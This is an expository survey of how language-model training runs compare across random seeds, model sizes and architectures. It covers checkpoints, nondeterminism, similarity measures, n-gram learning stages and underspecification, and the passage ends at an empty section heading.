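# Consistency of neural network development across random seeds and model sizes

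## Random seeds, checkpoints and how training runs are compared

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the function does some task well. Software draws the starting weights at random and shuffles the training examples, so two runs of the same program on the same data end with different weights. Experiments are needed to find out whether the two networks still develop alike, going through the same stages at comparable points and forming the same internal structures, and whether small networks develop like large ones. These questions matter most for the largest language models, because developers usually train such a model only once, and anyone who studies it must generalise from a single run.

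Some researchers think language models develop along a common path that changes little with seed or model size. Others treat a training run as one draw from a varied distribution, so a finding from one run may not hold in the next. A third group takes a middle position, expecting the broad stages to recur across runs but details such as the specific answers, components and training steps to differ.

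### Training a language model

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Language models are usually transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a block of simple units called neurons, which process each position separately.

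Training begins with initialization, which sets the model's weights to random values. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the training of BERT, an early Google model that fills in masked words. They drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, with the tails cut off. A newly initialized model gives nearly equal probability to every token.

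Then come the steps, often hundreds of thousands of them. At each step the program takes a batch of text sequences, computes the model's predictions and measures the loss, which for a model that predicts the next token is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $s_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $s_{<t}$ for the text before it. The loss is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens that in fact came next. The program then computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

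$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k \nabla L(\theta_k)$$

(Practical optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient using a memory of earlier ones, but the principle is the same.)

The factor $\eta_k$ is the learning rate. Its schedule starts with a warm-up, when it rises from near zero because large updates to random weights can ruin a run, and then it decays. In Pythia, a standard family of open models from the research group EleutherAI (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023), the learning rate peaks within roughly the first 2,000 steps and then follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of the peak at step 143,000. Every seed goes through warm-up at the same steps, so the shared schedule could by itself make stages of development occur at the same time across seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) raise this concern about their own results in *Convergence and Divergence of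 Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, because the fastest changes they measure occur early, when warm-up may distort the results.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. Biderman and colleagues kept 154 for each model: one at initialization, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 on. The changes across a run's checkpoints make up its developmental trajectory. A stage is a stretch of that trajectory in which one kind of change dominates, with a measurable transition at each end. The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can date a transition. If a structure is absent at step 512 and present at step 1,000, it formed somewhere in between, and if two seeds form it at different steps within that gap, the checkpoints will not show the difference.

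Two transitions are often discussed in this literature, the formation of induction heads and grokking. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For example, if "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared in a text, an induction head predicts "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". Grokking is a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. Researchers study it mostly in small networks trained on arithmetic tasks, where accuracy on unseen problems can stay near chance for thousands of steps after the network gets every training problem right.

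### What a seed fixes

Computers generate "random" numbers with a deterministic algorithm, and the random seed is the number that starts it off. The same seed gives the same draws. In most experiments one seed governs both the initialization and the data order, which means that a difference between two runs cannot be traced to either. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection contains six extra runs of a 160-million-parameter model that pull the two apart: three differ from the standard run only in the data seed, and three only in the seed for the starting weights. (A parameter is a single adjustable number, and model sizes count parameters.)

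"Data order" is a loose term. The Pythia code shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so a new seed changes the sequences themselves as well as their order. For this reason, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "batch composition" in *PolyPythias*.

Two training runs with identical seeds can diverge because a seed does not fix the arithmetic, an effect called hardware nondeterminism. Chips round after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the two small numbers are added first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the pieces in a pattern that depends on the hardware. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) also points to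 software causes, including the automatic choice of algorithms and atomic operations, in which parallel threads add to one number in whatever order they arrive.

*OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a training run that outsiders can audit step by step, distinguishes deterministic computations, which return the same result every time on the same machine, from bitwise reproducible ones, which also return the same bits on different hardware. A deterministic run can therefore still give different results on another model of GPU. Engineers can remove much of the variation with effort. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 made their training software deterministic from end to end, which required replacing a standard matrix-multiplication library with their own.

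A seed also doesn't control changes that people make during a run. When training diverged on BLOOM, an open family of models with up to 176 billion parameters, the developers went back to an earlier point and skipped the text that had caused the problem. Biderman and colleagues note that the BLOOM models therefore trained on slightly different data, and that these differences are undocumented.

### Levels at which two runs can match

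Two runs with different seeds can reach the same loss while predicting individual tokens differently. For example, on a text of two tokens, run A might give the correct tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while run B gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Both runs have an average loss of 0.92.

Like loss, accuracy on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) can be the same for runs that behave differently. Two runs that each answer 60% of the questions correctly may succeed on exactly the same ones, or may both be right on only 20% of the full set. Runs with equal loss can also differ in accuracy, because when two answers are nearly tied, a tiny shift in probability can change the model's choice while barely changing the loss.

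To compare individual answers, van der Wal and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement with a correction for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer and $p_e$ the share on which they would coincide by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement 0. Fehlauer and colleagues compare whole probability distributions instead, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

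$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{s} p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

which is zero only if runs $p$ and $q$ give every possible next token $s$ the same probability. They average it over many contexts and over pairs of seeds. Their reason for not simply correlating the two runs' predictions is instructive. Two models that ignore context, and differ only in how sharply they favour frequent words, correlate almost perfectly although their distributions differ. Two untrained models have a correlation near zero although both are close to uniform.

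Networks trained from different seeds can also be compared by their internal representations. For a given set of $N$ inputs, a layer of $D$ neurons produces an $N \times D$ table of activations, which is the layer's representation of those inputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) stress in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that similar outputs can come from different representations, and that representations which look similar can lead to different outputs. Whether two seeds count as sharing their representations also depends on which differences the similarity measure ignores. Most measures ignore the order of the columns, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, and many ignore rotations. If a measure ignores every invertible linear transformation, and the layer has more neurons than there are test inputs, it treats all tables of full rank as equivalent.

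A circuit is a set of heads and neurons that together carry out an identifiable computation. Two networks may hold the same information at some layer even though one computed it with a single head and the other with several, so matching representations do not establish that the circuits match. Comparing circuits means checking, for example, whether both runs have an induction head, which layer it is in, and at which training step it appears. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) makes this comparison for attention heads that appear to help with ambiguous words, across nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model.

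Weights are the finest level, and at first sight the natural one, but a direct comparison of them is close to meaningless. Consider one hidden layer with $n$ neurons. On an input $x$ its contribution to the next layer is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are neuron $j$'s incoming weights and bias, $a_j$ its outgoing weights and $\sigma$ a fixed nonlinear function. Now exchange neurons 1 and 2, moving all of each neuron's weights along with it. Two terms of the sum trade places, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes out, and the total stays the same for every input. The weights have changed and the function has not. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) counts the equivalent settings: if no two neurons in a layer are alike, their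 number is the product of the factorials of the hidden layers' widths. One layer of ten neurons gives 3,628,800 of them; one of 512 neurons gives a number with 1,167 digits.

Reordering is only one of these symmetries. With the common ReLU function, which passes positive inputs through and turns negative ones into zero, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. Attention heads have still more freedom. A head scores pairs of positions through the product of two weight matrices, the query and key matrices, and Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, show that one can multiply one of them by any invertible matrix and compensate in the other. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes networks from different initializations as "far apart in parameter space" while they express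 similar functions, which is unsurprising given these symmetries. Some of that distance may come only from the order in which neurons are numbered. Identical weights, however, guarantee a match at every other level, up to rounding.

### Clocks

Training steps work well for comparing when runs that differ only in seed reach a stage, but they mislead across training recipes because the amount of text per step differs. A Pythia batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, so step 1,000 falls at about 2 billion tokens and the full run of 143,000 steps ends at about 300 billion. For *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained the Parc models to compare architectures. Parc batches hold 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, a quarter as many tokens as Pythia's. The Parc runs end at step 4,000,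 after the same number of tokens as Pythia's step 1,000.

Tokens, in turn, leave out the size of the model. The amount of computation in a run is roughly

$$C = 6ND$$

operations for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, the approximation that Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, adopt. At step 1,000 the 70-million- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models have processed exactly the same text in the same order. By then, however, the larger one has used more computation than the smaller one uses in its whole run. A transition that happened at step 1,000 in both would be simultaneous on the token clock and nowhere near it on the compute clock.

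Checkpoints can also be matched by the fraction of the planned run completed. For Pythia this is the same as matching by step, since every size trains for the same number of steps. In the DataDecide suite each model gets 100 tokens per parameter, so halfway through training a model with 1 billion parameters has processed about 50 billion tokens and one with 150 million has processed about 7.5 billion. Matching by fraction is still worth considering because the learning rate decay depends on how much of the run is complete.

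Finally, researchers can compare models at the points where they reach the same loss. Larger models usually reach a given loss in fewer steps, so stages that seem to occur at different times by other measures may occur at the same loss. The models must be tested on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. The method also breaks down during a loss spike, a sudden rise in training loss, because the model returns to loss values it had already passed.

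### The multi-seed suites

Most of the evidence comes from a few multi-seed suites, which are sets of models that share a recipe, differ in their seeds and come with checkpoints. In their work on BERT, Sellam and colleagues explain that researchers need to repeat training to draw conclusions about the training procedure rather than about a single trained model. Biderman and colleagues trained one copy of each Pythia model on each version of their data, after estimating that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million in computing.

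Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2021) released repeated training runs of OpenAI's GPT-2 as part of its Mistral project, which is unrelated to the French company. PolyPythias adds nine runs with new seeds to the existing run at each of Pythia's five smallest sizes. DataDecide varies the training text as well as the seed, using 25 "recipes" of sources and filters. The Parc suite includes three architectures: a transformer, Mamba and RWKV. For any given seed, all three process the same sequences at the same steps.

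| Suite | Sizes (parameters) | Runs | Checkpoints | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | BERT-Base (12 layers) | 25 | Final one for all; 28 more for each of 5 runs | Initialization and data order |
| Mistral GPT-2 | 124M, 355M | 5 per size | 610 per run | Random seed |
| PolyPythias | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | 10 per size | 154 per run | Initialization and batch composition; only one of them in 6 extra 160M runs |
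| DataDecide | 14 sizes, 4M to 1B | 3 per size and recipe | Over 30,000 in total | Initialization and data order; 25 data recipes |
| Parc | 130M, 160M, 169M | 6 per architecture | 73 per run | Initialization and data order; 3 architectures |

Some of these suites are more limited than the table suggests. In DataDecide, all three seeds run to completion only at 1 billion parameters; at smaller sizes, the second and third stop at 25% of the target compute budget. One of the larger Mistral runs, seed 21, has a known fault, and Michaelov and colleagues exclude it from their analysis. The first MultiBERTs checkpoint after initialization comes at step 20,000, or 2.6 billion tokens into training (at 256 sequences of 512 tokens per step), which is too late to observe the earliest stages. No suite in the table goes beyond 1 billion parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another group's set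 of ten 7-billion-parameter runs, with 21 checkpoints under analysis, but that group has not released the checkpoints.

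## The view that language models develop along a common path

Researchers who think that language models share a path argue mainly from the training task. Every run has to predict ordinary text, which has the same statistics whichever seed shuffles it. The word "the" appears in nearly every sequence of every batch, while a rare idiom may take thousands of batches to appear often enough for a network to learn it. Any network that reduces its loss step by step will therefore tend to learn the same patterns first. Michaelov and colleagues suspect that the task matters more than the details of the model, and that a network may have to make cruder predictions before it can make mature ones. The seed would then affect a network's final weights, and perhaps exactly when each change occurs, but not the order of the changes.

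### Early evidence from small GPT-2 models

Some of the early evidence concerned grammar. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) trained very small versions of GPT-2 from four random initializations and compared their scores on a range of grammatical phenomena. After 10,000 steps, the models' scores already correlated strongly with one another, although the models still predicted text badly. Their perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 10.9 at that point and fell to 6.7 by step 70,000. Models trained on different data also learned the phenomena in much the same order.

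Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, studied how models learn individual tokens. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters five times, using a new seed and data shuffle each time, and saved 222 checkpoints per run. At every checkpoint they measured the model's surprisal, $-\log_2 p$, on one million tokens of unseen text. This gave them a learning curve for each token in each run.

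The five runs produced similar nonsense at first. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens they generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, most completions were coherent sentences. Individual tokens also had similar learning curves across runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. On some tokens, such as the second half of the product name "fastlane", predictions improved and then got worse again, with similar peaks and dips in all five runs.

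Chang and colleagues base one of the better arguments for a common path on these shared irregularities. Each run processed the text in a different order, so a particular batch cannot have caused a sudden change that all five runs share. The mix of text did not change during training either, so the network itself must have reached a state that made the next change possible. If some abilities can only develop after others, every run has to acquire them in that order.

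### From word frequencies to longer sequences

The best-documented stages on the proposed path involve n-grams. An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ words, and an n-gram model predicts a word from the $n-1$ words before it, purely by counting:

$$\hat p(w_i \mid w_{i-n+1}\dots w_{i-1}) = \frac{c(w_{i-n+1}\dots w_i)}{c(w_{i-n+1}\dots w_{i-1})}$$

where $c$ is the number of times a sequence occurs in the corpus. Take the sentence "She poured him a cup of tea". A unigram model ($n=1$) ignores the context and gives "tea" its share of all the words in the corpus, perhaps 1 in 20,000. A bigram model ($n=2$) considers only how often "tea" follows "of", which might be 1 time in 5,000. A trigram model ($n=3$) uses "cup of". If that phrase occurs 1,000 times and "tea" comes next in 300 of them, the probability is 0.3.

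In Chang and colleagues' GPT-2 runs, the models' predictions most resembled those of a unigram model around step 1,000, then those of a bigram model, a trigram model, and so on up to $n=5$.

Michaelov and colleagues tested how far this sequence generalises by examining 1,418 model instances, counting each checkpoint of each seed separately. They used the Pythia models between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, trained on a text collection called the Pile; the Mistral GPT-2 models, trained on another collection called OpenWebText; and their own Parc models. Two of the three Parc architectures, Mamba and RWKV, carry a running summary of the text from one token to the next, whereas a transformer uses attention heads to look back over the text.

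Michaelov and colleagues tested the models on about 78,000 sentences from the web that appear in neither training corpus. For one word in each sentence, they compared the model's log-probability with the log-probability from n-gram counts in that model's training text. When a sequence never occurred there, they dropped its first word and multiplied the shorter sequence's estimate by 0.4. During training, the correlation with unigram probability peaked first and then declined, and peaks for larger $n$ followed. This happened with both corpora, in all three architectures and at all model sizes. The correlation with short n-grams fell further in larger models than in smaller ones.

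Differences between seeds were so small that the confidence intervals are mostly invisible in the plots. Among the Parc models, predicted probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more at every checkpoint analysed from step 80 on, which is about 42 million tokens, or 2%, into a run. This held both between seeds of one architecture and between architectures, including between a transformer and a recurrent network with different seeds.

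Michaelov and colleagues also asked how much of a model's behaviour three simple cues could explain together. They fitted the regression

$$\log p_{\text{model}}(w) \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log \hat p_{1}(w) + \beta_2 \log \hat p_{5}(w) + \beta_3\, \mathrm{sim}(w)$$

where $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_5$ are the unigram and 5-gram probabilities and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how close the word is in meaning to the words before it. In a first phase the weight on word frequency shoots up. In a second it falls while the weight on 5-grams rises, and in a third both settle. The regression explains up to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities, but this much-quoted figure describes a brief period early in training. The fit peaks at between 86% and 98%, depending on the model, at the moment when word frequency has most influence. It then drops sharply, though it stays above 50% even in the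 largest models. The 98% shows how crude the models are at that stage, and how alike in their crudeness.

### Benchmarks and linguistic probes

The common-path view would be less interesting if it covered only the early, simple stage in which language models match n-gram models. Van der Wal and colleagues used the PolyPythias runs to study abilities and internal representations.

They tested the models on eight question-answering and language benchmarks. Four of these were too hard for any of the models, which scored near chance. On the other four, larger models did better, seeds of the same size mostly stayed close together, and accuracy began to improve near step 1,000 at every size. That date is approximate, because the evaluation used checkpoints at steps 512, 1,000 and 3,000 and then only every 10,000 steps. A later decline was also widely shared. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000 accuracy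 dropped at every size except 410 million, and most of all in the smallest models. van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to "saturation", in which a small model's internal vectors have too few dimensions for the range of predictions it needs to make. (On single answers, the agreement between seeds was only moderate.)

Gender bias also appeared at a consistent stage of training. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models started to learn grammatical gender agreement and shifted abruptly towards a strong preference for male words in simple sentence templates.

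Van der Wal and colleagues studied representations by training probes, which are small classifiers that predict some property of a token from the model's internal activations. At each checkpoint, they computed a weighted average of a token's activation vectors $h_l(x)$ across all layers $l$, $h(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l h_l(x)$. A linear classifier then predicted a label from $h(x)$. The seven tasks were part of speech, grammatical dependencies, the meaning category of a word, named entities such as people and places, coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing), sentiment and topic. Since a flexible probe can learn to assign labels even from random activations, the training objective penalised complicated probes.

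They then tracked three measures through training. Macro-F1 combines the probe's precision and recall for each label and gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. The codelength ratio is the number of bits needed to describe the correct labels using the model's activations, divided by the number needed using the untrained model's activations. A ratio near 0 means the information is easy to extract. The subspace angle compares the probes from two consecutive checkpoints. At 0° the probes use the same directions in activation space, and at 90° the directions are unrelated.

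| Measure | Course during training | Mean correlation between model sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | Improves from about step 1,000, levels off near step 10,000 | 0.99 |
| Codelength ratio | Improves from about step 1,000, levels off near step 10,000 | 0.98 |
| Subspace angle | Rises until about step 1,000, stays high until step 10,000, then falls to around 20° | 0.94 |

To calculate the correlations, van der Wal and colleagues joined a measure's values for all seven tasks at all checkpoints into one series per model size, then correlated the series for each pair of sizes. They conclude that the representational stability of small models strongly predicts that of larger ones.

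The method makes these impressive correlations easier to get. A correlation ignores differences in level, so a model whose scores go 10, 20, 30 correlates perfectly with one whose scores go 50, 60, 70. Each series also contains all seven tasks, so a task that is easy at every size raises the correlation even if models of different sizes learn it at different times. The correlations are therefore better evidence that development has a similar shape across model sizes than that it follows the same timetable.

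*PolyPythias* is also inconsistent about when the most important phase of training occurs. The introduction describes an initial phase from step 1,000 to 10,000 and a "critical" phase from step 10,000 to 100,000. A heading in the discussion repeats the later range, but the text below it places most of the learning between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The probing results fit the earlier range better, since macro-F1 and the codelength ratio have nearly reached their final values by step 10,000.

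### The order of skills in larger models

The newest support comes from models well above the size of the PolyPythias. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared ten models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, from four families with different training data. They tested the models on 91 small tasks, such as copying a word, turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. Of these, 38 chained simpler tasks, for example by asking for "running" in capital letters.

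For each model, Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed 80%. Across the 45 pairs of models, the correlation between rankings averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Models learned copying and simple coreference early, followed by changes of case, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. They usually learned chained tasks no earlier than the component tasks, although 22 of 76 chained tasks came before at least one of their components.

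This is good evidence that the order in which skills appear is not specific to one model suite or dataset. However, the result depends on how one decides that a model has acquired a skill. When Liu and colleagues set the threshold at a fraction of each model's own best score, agreement between models dropped substantially. Their explanation is that a weak model can reach a fraction of a poor best score early without being good at the task. This is reasonable, but it limits the claim to the order in which skills become usable. The study also has only one run per model, with checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart, so it cannot separate the effect of the seed from that of the training recipe.

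### Averages and single predictions

Much of the case rests on correlations over many words, and these can be high while two runs disagree considerably about individual words. Suppose that each run's log-probability for a word is the sum of a part that both runs share, with variance $V_s$ across words, and an independent part with variance $V_i$. The correlation between the runs is then

$$r = \frac{V_s}{V_s + V_i}$$

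Log-probabilities vary widely between words, largely because some words are much more common than others, and this makes $V_s$ large. If their standard deviation is 4 bits and the correlation between two runs is 0.93, the independent part of each run has a standard deviation of about 1.06 bits. The two runs then typically differ by 1.5 bits on a given word, or nearly a factor of three in probability.

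Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of different Pythia seeds diverge between roughly steps 256 and 2,000 while the loss of every run keeps falling, so the runs are all improving, but in different ways. On rare words, the seeds' predictions end up further apart than they were before training. Chang and colleagues found a milder divergence. The correlation between their runs was highest when the models imitated word frequencies, and it dipped as they began to use longer contexts. It still stayed above 0.95 after step 1,000, which shows that correlation is not very sensitive to such differences.

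Defenders of the common path can answer with the learning curves of single tokens, which involve no averaging over words. The 99.93% figure is less decisive than it looks, because it compares a token with all the others, most of which differ from it in frequency, and frequency alone accounts for 76% of the variance in when a token is learned. Better evidence comes from what Chang and colleagues call forgettability, the total amount by which predictions for a token get worse during training. Frequency and the other text features they tried explain only 27% of the variance in forgettability, yet a token's forgettability in one run correlates at 0.79 with its forgettability in another, so something beyond these features makes predictions for the same tokens get worse in different runs.

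### The shared learning-rate schedule

The PolyPythias lend some support to the worry that runs with different seeds resemble each other because they share a learning-rate schedule. The subspace angle peaks around step 2,000, when warm-up ends, and then declines along with the learning rate. Representations can change quickly when updates are large and slowly when they are small without following a common developmental programme. The argument from sudden changes does not rule out the effect of the schedule either, because the five GPT-2 runs were trained on different text at a given step but had the same learning rate.

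Experiments on loss show how strong this influence can be. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on generated images and on chess games. They gave each size $p$ the number of tokens $t^*(p)$ that makes the best use of computation, and rescaled its loss curve:

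$$\ell(x,p) = \frac{L(x\,t^*(p),\,p) - L_0}{L(t^*(p),\,p) - L_0}$$

Here $x$ is the fraction of training completed and $L_0$ is an estimate of the loss that no model can get below. After this rescaling, the curves of all sizes lie on top of one another. When the learning rate decays to zero, the remaining differences between sizes are, for much of the run, smaller than the differences between seeds of a single size. The models' losses therefore closely follow a common path, but that path depends on the schedule as well as the models, since every schedule produced a different curve.

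Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, identified the relevant quantity as the learning rate divided by the overall size of the weights, $\eta_k / \lVert W_k \rVert$. They gave pairs of runs the same ratio at every step but widely different learning rates. With the same seeds, the two loss curves typically stayed within 0.0025 of each other, in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Changing only a seed in a 124-million-parameter model moved the loss by 0.011 to 0.016. Two runs can therefore have nearly the same loss curve because of their training schedules, regardless of what they are learning.

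The best reply is that the n-gram sequence appears under very different training regimes. Chang and colleagues trained their GPT-2 models for a million steps of about 33,000 tokens each, so their runs had many more steps than Pythia's, and much smaller ones. For the Parc models, Michaelov and colleagues copied the settings of each architecture's original training where they could, so the three architectures may have had different learning rates. The stages came in the same order in all these runs, but their timing differed. The GPT-2 models most resembled a unigram model around step 1,000, after 33 million tokens. In Pythia, the results of Fehlauer and colleagues place this peak around step 256, after more than 500 million tokens. The training schedule may well determine when a stage begins, but it is a poor explanation for why bigrams follow unigrams.

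In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) tested the effect of data order by training Pythia models on text that they had either shuffled or sorted, for instance by word frequency. They identified phases from 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size. The smaller models went through the same sequence of phases in either case, and sorting mainly changed how long they spent in each. This makes it unlikely that the sequence depends on shuffled text. It does not answer the objection about the learning-rate schedule, because Elgaar and Amiri used the same learning rates for every ordering and the statistics they tracked depend directly on those rates. A more direct test would be to train one model under several schedules and compare the order in which it gains abilities, rather than its loss.

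### Beyond 410 million parameters

Repeated runs that could directly show a common path are scarce above 410 million parameters, the largest size in the PolyPythias. Van der Wal and colleagues found runs that clearly left the path only at that size. Michaelov and colleagues had one run for each of the five larger Pythia models, which range from 1 billion to 12 billion parameters.

These single runs are still some evidence of a common path. If development at that scale varied widely with the seed, all five would be unlikely to go through the n-gram stages in the same order as the small models. But the five runs are not independent, because all the original Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order. The comparison by Liu, Sun and colleagues helps address this because it includes models of 7 and 13 billion parameters from other families.

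Similar development across architectures adds to the evidence for a common path, but does not extend it to larger models or longer training. The Mamba and RWKV models have at most 169 million parameters and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens, the point at which Pythia's benchmark scores begin to rise. By then a model has learned little beyond n-gram statistics. Word frequency, n-grams and similarity of meaning lose the most explanatory power late in the training of the largest Pythia models, just as those models begin to outperform the smaller ones on benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues infer that the large models have started to rely on more complex cues. Because there is only one run at each of those sizes, it is impossible to tell whether a model trained from another seed would rely on the same cues.

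## The view that a training run is one draw from a varied distribution

Some researchers doubt that one training run can represent the others. In their view, the recipe and model size determine only a distribution of possible outcomes, and the seed selects one. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained as many as 250 copies of the same small model and found that results on some tasks were bimodal, with one group of copies succeeding and another failing. The share of successful copies grew gradually with model size, although training only one model at each size could make the ability seem to appear suddenly.

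### A hundred copies of BERT

The argument goes back to tests of how models handle inputs unlike their training data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took one trained copy of BERT and trained it further (fine-tuned it) 100 separate times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. On new examples from the same source, every fine-tuned copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

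McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. A model that only checks whether the words of the second sentence appear in the first will predict that "the cook thanked the waiter" implies "the waiter thanked the cook". On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across the 100 copies, with a mean of 19%, compared with 50% for guessing. The copies had learned quite different things about syntax, even though they scored about the same on the ordinary test.

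These accuracies spread over a wide range and did not form two clear groups, but there is still some sign of a division among the models. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that used syntax and those that relied on shared words lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space.

### Underspecification

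D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, offered a general explanation. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on data like the training data. If $R_P(f)$ is the expected loss of model $f$ on the training distribution $P$, one can write this set of models as

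$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. The training procedure has no means of choosing between the members of $\mathcal{F}^*$, so arbitrary details such as the seed decide which one it returns. Two members can behave very differently on data from another distribution.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in several fields by repeating training. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. The copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones. But on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, the standard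 deviation was only 0.2 points.

McCoy and colleagues had suspected that their models would vary even more if pretraining, the initial training on general text, also differed between runs. D'Amour and colleagues repeated pretraining, training the larger version of BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuning each copy 20 times. On a sentence-similarity task, all the models' scores correlated well with human ratings, at between 0.87 and 0.90. But some models associated professions with men or women much more strongly than others did, and both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds affected this.

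They also examined two medical systems, with ten copies of each. Copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test (p = 0.007). The evidence was weaker for a classifier of skin conditions, whose accuracy seemed to vary more for some skin types than for patients overall. The variation was hard to explain by sampling noise for only one of the four skin types they tested.

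### Two rules for forming a question

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) showed that outcomes cluster, which neither of these studies did. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, they trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, a grammar task with two competing solutions. For the statement "The cat that can't swim can climb", a linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and gives "Can't the cat that swim can climb?" The correct, hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause and gives "Can the cat that can't swim climb?" The two rules agree on every training question and differ on every sentence in the final test. A model scores 100% on that test if it always applies the hierarchical rule and 0% if it always applies the linear rule.

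The models also practised copying statements. Some statements had a clause in the middle, like the one about the cat, which favours the hierarchical rule, while others had it at the end, which favours the linear rule. Qin and colleagues varied the proportions and trained 50 seeds on each mixture. Every run mastered the ambiguous questions. On the final test, the runs whose accuracy held steady during training ended at either 0% or 100%.

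Many other runs never settled, however. To measure this, Qin and colleagues recorded the accuracy every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the changes:

$$TV = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \left|\mathrm{Acc}_t - \mathrm{Acc}_{t-1}\right|$$

Runs with a high value alternated between the two rules, and their final accuracy depended partly on when training stopped. The results were clearly bimodal only after Qin and colleagues excluded these runs.

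The variety of the training data also mattered. When the copied statements had clauses in the middle but used fewer than five sentence structures, models memorised the structures and learned no general rule. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable. With 50 or more, runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. The seed therefore had most influence when the data only weakly favoured one solution. Ordinary pretraining text contains far more than 50 sentence structures, so real language models might vary less than these models, at least for common grammatical rules.

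### The dispute over emergent abilities

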